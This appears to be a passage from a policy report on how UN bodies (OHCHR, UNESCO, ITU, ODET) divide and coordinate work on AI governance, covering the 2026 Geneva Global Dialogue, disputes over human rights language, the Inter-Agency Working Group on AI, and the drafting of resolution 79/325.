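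The seller has responsibilities too. Under the Guiding Principles, it should consider how this police force is likely to use the cameras, and refuse the sale if it can't reduce a serious risk. The Working Group would have the ministry write human rights requirements into the tender.

The difference matters most after something goes wrong. Someone arrested because of a false match could go to court and, if the country has accepted the procedure, complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee. UNESCO has no equivalent procedure for individuals under the Recommendation. The Recommendation does cover some countries that the Covenant does not, however. China has signed but not ratified the Covenant, and Saudi Arabia has done neither, but both are UNESCO members. An official who has to sign a contract next month would also find UNESCO's questionnaire easier to use than a body of treaty law.

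### What they contributed in Geneva

UNESCO works in the joint secretariat. Its director-general, Khaled El-Enany, also spoke at the opening and was due to appear with El Salvador's vice-president in the session on AI divides, according to the programme in the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

OHCHR was outside the secretariat, but it could shape one of the four themes because it led the preparation of the human rights session with the World Bank. Peggy Hicks, an OHCHR director, opened the session on 7 July and kept it to time. In the UN's automatic transcript, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, the World Bank's representative credits OHCHR with much of the hard work.

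Türk argued for regulation in his speech. He pointed out that new medicines go through years of trials before they reach patients, and asked whether AI gets the same care. He rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation, since safety rules are the reason people trust medicines and aircraft. The comparison works better for a diagnostic tool, which has a defined use to test, than for a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of tasks.

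His most concrete point was that human oversight must not be "just a rubber stamp". It needs an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to change a system's decision or stop the system. An official with two minutes to review each automated decision on a welfare claim would not have enough time to meet this standard.

Speakers disagreed over whether existing rights are enough. Sima Bahous, head of UN Women, said the principles were well established but implementation and accountability were missing. She cited research in which 44% of the AI systems assessed showed gender bias. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a Moroccan minister, thought existing rights seemed insufficient because an algorithm's psychological manipulation of a child is hard to measure or even notice. Bahous's view fits a biased hiring tool, which discrimination law can already address. The minister's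 concern about manipulation is reasonable, but violations of a new right would be just as hard to prove.

Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026) called for binding standards on surveillance technology and a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of international law, especially in war. Türk also raised the military use of AI. Military uses are outside the Dialogue's remit, but police and armed forces can buy the same surveillance software.

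The session ran at the same time as the one on safe and trustworthy AI. A country with only one AI specialist in Geneva had to choose between them, even though human oversight is relevant to both.

### The split over human rights language

The Group of 77 (2026), the UN's main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in its joint statement with China. The group described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for training, finance and technology. It praised the UN's AI work and named ODET, the UN Development Programme, UNESCO and ITU, but not OHCHR. By contrast, the EU described its approach as "grounded in international human rights law" in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

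The EJIL: Talk! post concludes from such statements that countries are divided over the need for a global approach based on human rights. It found no reference to human rights in Japan's or Türkiye's statements either, while Australia's and Uruguay's did refer to human rights law. Uruguay had also delivered the Group of 77's statement. It was evidently willing to use human rights language for itself, but either did not try to include it in the bloc's statement or did not succeed.

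Leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence that a government opposes them. Japan belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries. The coalition used the Dialogue to ask for AI governance based on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Group of 77 also calls transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against discrimination "essential" in its statement. Governments could probably agree on many of these protections if they did not have to call them human rights.

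The wording matters, though, because a state that runs short of money can drop a development priority but is still bound by a treaty. During the negotiations on the Dialogue's founding resolution, the civil society group Global Partners Digital warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the draft had no clear links to OHCHR or the UN's procedures for reviewing countries' human rights records. The Group of 77 and China were also unhappy with the draft, because they wanted more support for developing countries in writing their own AI policies and laws.

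After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions complained that discussion of human rights had been uneven across the themes and that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked the Co-Chairs to acknowledge that international human rights law already applies to AI. They also wanted prohibitions or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. The Co-Chairs' third point of convergence, as UN ODET presents it, is that human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". This is weaker than what the coalitions asked for, because a government can consider a right and then decide against it.

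The coalitions also asked for adequate funding for OHCHR, including its advisory service. A separate proposal might give the office more influence over other UN bodies. In September 2025, as part of his UN80 reform programme, Guterres proposed a UN Human Rights Group, led by OHCHR, to coordinate human rights work across the UN system. OHCHR could use the group to raise concerns about other agencies' AI projects without waiting for an invitation. The group would not itself fund more advisers, and governments could still choose not to consult them.

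## How UN bodies coordinate on AI and where their mandates overlap

In 2025, 53 UN entities reported AI projects to ITU, and no office can order all of them to divide up the work. The heads of UN organisations coordinate through the Chief Executives Board, which the Secretary-General chairs. The Board can agree on a common text, but the specialized agencies remain independent. From 2020 to 2025, the Board worked on AI mainly through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI.

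### The Working Group and its products

The Board's policy committee, the High-level Committee on Programmes, created the group in October 2020, with ITU and UNESCO as co-leads. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, the group's remit was mostly internal. UN bodies were to exchange information, build their own skills, add to existing work and cooperate on training for governments. The Committee set up the group for a limited time, as it does with all its working groups.

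The group writes joint papers at the Committee's request. Members contribute information, ITU and UNESCO lead the drafting, and the Committee approves each paper before it goes to the Board. The group finished its 2024 white paper in about five months, which is quick for a document from more than 40 organisations.

In 2022, a year after UNESCO's Recommendation, the group wrote ten principles for the UN's own use of AI, based on ethics and human rights. They apply throughout an AI system's life, so a relief agency using software to sort aid applications, for instance, should follow them from the first design until it switches the system off. The Board endorsed the principles that September, but each organisation has to put them into its own rules. Two years later the group was still recommending that UN bodies write or update internal AI policies, so some had evidently made little progress.

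The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) is the group's most substantial product. It surveys UN treaties, standards and guidelines that could apply to AI, and the functions UN bodies already perform, from research to monitoring. The group found that no single institutional model suits all of these functions and that the UN would benefit from continuing "a networked approach", in which many bodies cooperate. It drew lessons from international oversight of aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, but warned that AI is more decentralised. Copies of a downloadable model, for example, may be anywhere, so they are harder for an inspector to count than reactors. The group's recommendations include a combined toolbox of UN guidance for governments, more in-house expertise, and "sandboxes", or controlled settings, for developing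 common ways to assess AI risks.

The organisations that reached this conclusion had an interest in it, since most of them would have had a smaller role if one body took over. They may still be right, because AI in medicine and AI in aviation need different experts. But an outside author might have pressed harder on which bodies should stop doing what. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO told the Committee that the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose proposals fed into the Compact, had drawn on the paper's analysis.

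### Mapping and duplication

The group's latest product is the UN AI Resource Hub, a public database that UNDP, ITU and UNESCO built together. It opened with over 700 AI initiatives and had over 800 by March 2026. Much of the information comes from a yearly report on UN activities on AI, which ITU compiles. The 2025 edition listed 729 projects, up 80% from 406 the year before. (ITU dates the two counts to 2023 and 2024 in one document and to 2024 and 2025 in another, probably because it sometimes goes by the year of the projects and sometimes by the year of the report.)

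The *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2026) lists reducing duplication as one of the Hub's purposes, but gives no example of projects that merged or closed. The increase from 406 to 729 doesn't show whether duplication has risen or fallen, because reporting may have improved and new projects may meet new needs. Finding out would require counting how many projects do the same thing for the same people, and nobody seems to have done so.

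A directory can help a programme officer who checks it. Someone planning an AI advice service for farmers in Lesotho could find that ITU already has one under way there with the UN's food agency, and join it. The directory is less useful once a donor has paid for a second service. Because its 100 or so AI activities were all its own, ITU could review them and consider which to close, but the Working Group has no such power over its members.

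### The Committee's decisions of 2024 and 2025

The Committee met in Madrid in October 2024, two weeks after governments adopted the Compact. Paragraph 72 of the Compact proposed an office to coordinate digital work across the UN system, but when the Committee met, it was unclear how that office would relate to the Working Group. ODET, which grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, now has the coordinating role.

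The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024) records that the group's co-chairs, Ramos and ITU's Tomas Lamanauskas, proposed a 12-month programme that included the toolbox, more cooperation on training, and outreach through AI for Good and UNESCO's Global Forum. ITU and UNESCO offered dedicated resources for it. Lamanauskas described the proposal as transitional because governments had yet to decide how to carry out the Compact. The Committee accepted the 12-month limit that the co-chairs had proposed.

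Members objected that the programme was too broad. They asked how it related to the proposed office and wanted a few activities that the group could finish within a year. Some suggested that the group keep to policy coherence and leave operational work and dealings with member states to forums with a mandate for them. The chair, Inger Andersen of the UN Environment Programme, reminded members that carrying out the Compact was beyond the Committee's remit. The Committee extended the group but asked the co-chairs to revise their plan.

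This left the group badly placed to help with the Dialogue, because much of a secretariat's work for a meeting of governments is dealing with governments. Yet ten months after Madrid, the General Assembly named the group in resolution 79/325 as a source of support for the Dialogue.

In October 2025, within weeks of that resolution, the Committee ended the group's mandate. Members noted that the Committee's working groups are temporary and serve internal coordination. They said the UN still needed to coordinate its work on AI, and they supported turning the group into an independent mechanism outside the Committee. The decision to end the mandate seems to have resulted more from the Madrid discussion than from a judgment of the group's work.

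It is less clear whom the group now reports to. Neither the Board's overview nor ITU's web page on the group, *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, mentions a new parent body. The ITU page calls the group a "stable institutional coordination mechanism" with ITU and UNESCO as its supporting secretariat. As far as these documents show, the group answers to its own members and co-chairs. It is now permanent but no longer has the committee that used to check its papers. The General Assembly still gives it work. ITU reports that in a December 2025 resolution on the information society, the Assembly asked the group to map the UN's AI capacity-building.

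The Inter-Agency Working Group's closest link to the Secretary-General is through the Working Group on Digital Technologies, which ITU and ODET co-chair. The digital technologies group is part of the structure that Guterres set up in October 2024 to carry out the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is annexed. Its AI subgroup, led by ITU, ODET and UNESCO, follows up the Compact's AI provisions. The subgroup and the Inter-Agency Working Group now hold regular joint meetings, which let the subgroup pass on the views of the larger membership but give neither body authority over the other.

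### How governments rewrote the secretariat clause

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on resolution 79/325 from January to August 2025. The wording on who would support the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue changed several times. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* gives the dates of the drafts.

| Date in 2025 | Text | Who would provide support |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Elements paper | A secretariat "located within the UN, in coordination with UN agencies" |
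| 19 March | Zero draft | A secretariat drawing on ODET, ITU and UNESCO, among others |
| 15 May | First revision | Apparently the same three bodies |
| 4 June | Second revision | "UN system-wide capacities", with no body named |
| 24 June | Third revision | The same, including the capacities of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |
| 17 July | Fourth revision | Same wording as the third revision |
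| 26 August | Resolution 79/325 | Nearly the same wording as the third revision |

The March entry follows CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The May entry is an inference from CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), which lists the removal of the three names among the changes made in June.

Neither the drafts nor CADE's summaries identify the governments that asked for these changes, so their motives can only be guessed at. They may have dropped the names because the list had already caused an argument. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue ToR and Modalities*, from civil society groups, objected that the zero draft gave OHCHR no clearly defined role. Removing every name ended the dispute over who was missing, although OHCHR gained nothing by it. Cost may be another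 reason. The June text also limited the Secretary-General to existing resources, and governments worried about the budget would not have wanted to promise named bodies work that they might later ask to be paid for.

The third revision brought ITU and UNESCO back indirectly by referring to the Working Group, which they lead, but it did not restore the mention of ODET. This would have suited governments that preferred the agencies to the Secretariat, as well as those that simply wanted the whole UN system involved. In the same revision, negotiators added a paragraph on how UN agencies could help with capacity-building. The addition fits the Group of 77's wish for more support for developing countries, though the texts do not link the paragraph to the group.

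Despite the redrafting, the bodies named in March 2025 still got the work, and OHCHR remained outside. ITU and UNESCO coordinate the Dialogue's joint secretariat, and ODET coordinates a similar one for the Panel, according to ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026). The looser wording does make it easier for the Secretary-General to change the arrangement, because he would not need the Assembly to amend the resolution.

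### Where the mandates overlap

The overlap between ITU and UNESCO is easiest to see in their assessments of countries. UNESCO's readiness assessment and ITU's 2025 survey of its member states both cover policy, infrastructure and skills. ITU also has its own AI readiness framework, which focuses more on particular sectors and on ITU's standards, so it doesn't simply repeat UNESCO's work. But an official in a small ministry could easily have to answer similar questions twice. Members of the Committee suggested in Madrid that UN bodies align their research on readiness tools. ITU and UNESCO do work together on training, and scheduled a joint course on AI for the public sector in Nairobi for May 2026.

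ODET's coordinating role under the Compact overlaps with that of ITU and UNESCO, which lead the Working Group. In its April 2026 report, ITU argued that making better use of experts already in the UN system could prevent "duplicative mandates within the Secretariat". ITU did not mention ODET in that passage, but ODET is the Secretariat office closest to ITU's field. ITU had an interest in the argument because it leads the expert-sharing scheme it was recommending.

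The split between Geneva and New York adds to the number of meetings. In Geneva, ITU runs the secretariat of the UN Group on the Information Society, in which 31 UN bodies follow up the information society summits of 2003 and 2005. The Compact was negotiated in New York and addresses many of the same issues. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review by the German internet registry, describes a road map that the UN Group presented in April 2026 to prevent the two processes from duplicating work.

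The Internet Governance Forum, another yearly UN meeting, is also setting up a policy network on AI. DENIC found few links between the Forum and the Scientific Panel. Participants at a European meeting in May proposed that the Panel and the Forum's advisory group exchange non-voting representatives, which would take few resources and would at least let each body know what the other is planning. For now, a campaign group that wants to influence the UN on AI has to follow the Forum, the information society process and the Dialogue, and few groups have the means to follow all three closely. Diplomats have a similar problem, and the first Dialogue's Co-Chairs had to plan a trip from New York to Geneva in April 2026 to consult the missions and organisations there.

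### One lead body or several

A single lead body would give governments one place to take questions and one organisation to blame when something went wrong. It could also keep the files and contacts from one Dialogue to the next. With four bodies in the joint secretariat, each can assume that another is handling a difficult task. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed that the Dialogue produce a paper setting out options for institutional coherence. The paper was one of six results in a multi-year plan, all meant to fill gaps that member states had identified.

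However, it is hard to say which body should lead. The Assembly can instruct ODET, but ODET lacks ITU's standards groups and UNESCO's experience of assessing countries. ITU has the strongest technical base, but the United States has just tried to bar it from working on AI governance. UNESCO has the broadest ethics text but is about to lose the United States as a member. OHCHR would put human rights first, which the Group of 77 did not do in its joint statement in Geneva.

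Those weaknesses are a good argument for sharing the work. If the American proposal in Doha had passed in full, UNESCO and ODET could still have served the Dialogue. A single lead body that lost its mandate or its money would leave the meeting with no support. The agencies' independence is another obstacle to putting one body in charge. In a debate on the Board's work, one delegation insisted that nobody should impose system-wide approaches on UN organisations without the consent of their governing bodies (United Nations, 2025). Many governments would probably say the same about an organisation they valued.

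It seems best for several bodies to supply the expertise and for one of them to run the meeting. At present, ODET alone coordinates support for the Panel, but ITU and UNESCO share coordination of the Dialogue. If the two disagree about the programme or the budget, neither can overrule the other. The Secretary-General could fix this without a merger or a new resolution by stating publicly who decides.

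### Money and the UN80 reform

The UN system's revenue is projected to fall by about 20% between 2024 and 2027, which strengthens the case for removing duplication. The decline may also make this harder, because AI attracts donors, and an agency losing money elsewhere has a reason to keep its own AI projects even when another agency does something similar.

Coordination takes up staff time. ITU lists dozens of inter-agency groups it belongs to, and one official is a contact for more than a dozen of them, including the Compact's AI subgroup. An organisation that cuts staff will struggle to send people to all these meetings, and the smaller UN bodies will probably drop out first. ITU and UNESCO would then have even more influence over what the Working Group says on behalf of the UN system.

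Guterres's UN80 programme aims to make the UN system cheaper and more coherent. His report on structural changes, which IISD (2025) dates to 18 September 2025, proposes a shared store of UN data and a Technology Accelerator Platform to spread useful innovations. It also recommends studying mergers of development agencies, according to Global Issues' *UN80 Initiative* (2025), and most of its proposals need member states' approval. ITU's April 2026 account of the reform mentions no plan to merge ITU, UNESCO or ODET, and the digital proposals are mainly about sharing services.

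ITU co-leads the technology package, which includes the accelerator and the consolidation of the UN's digital infrastructure. ITU and UNDP also lead Expertise-on-Demand, which lets UN country teams borrow specialists from agencies. The heads of UN agencies endorsed the concept in January 2026. For example, a country team asked to help a health ministry choose an AI system could call in someone who already knows the subject instead of starting its own project. This could do more than the Resource Hub to reduce duplication, because it gives the team a practical alternative. It will work only if short-staffed agencies agree to lend specialists and someone pays for their time.

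On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on how it creates, carries out and reviews mandates, partly to avoid unnecessary duplication. The Assembly can use the resolution to adjust what it asks of ODET and OHCHR. But to trim ITU's or UNESCO's AI mandates, governments would have to agree on the changes separately in each agency.
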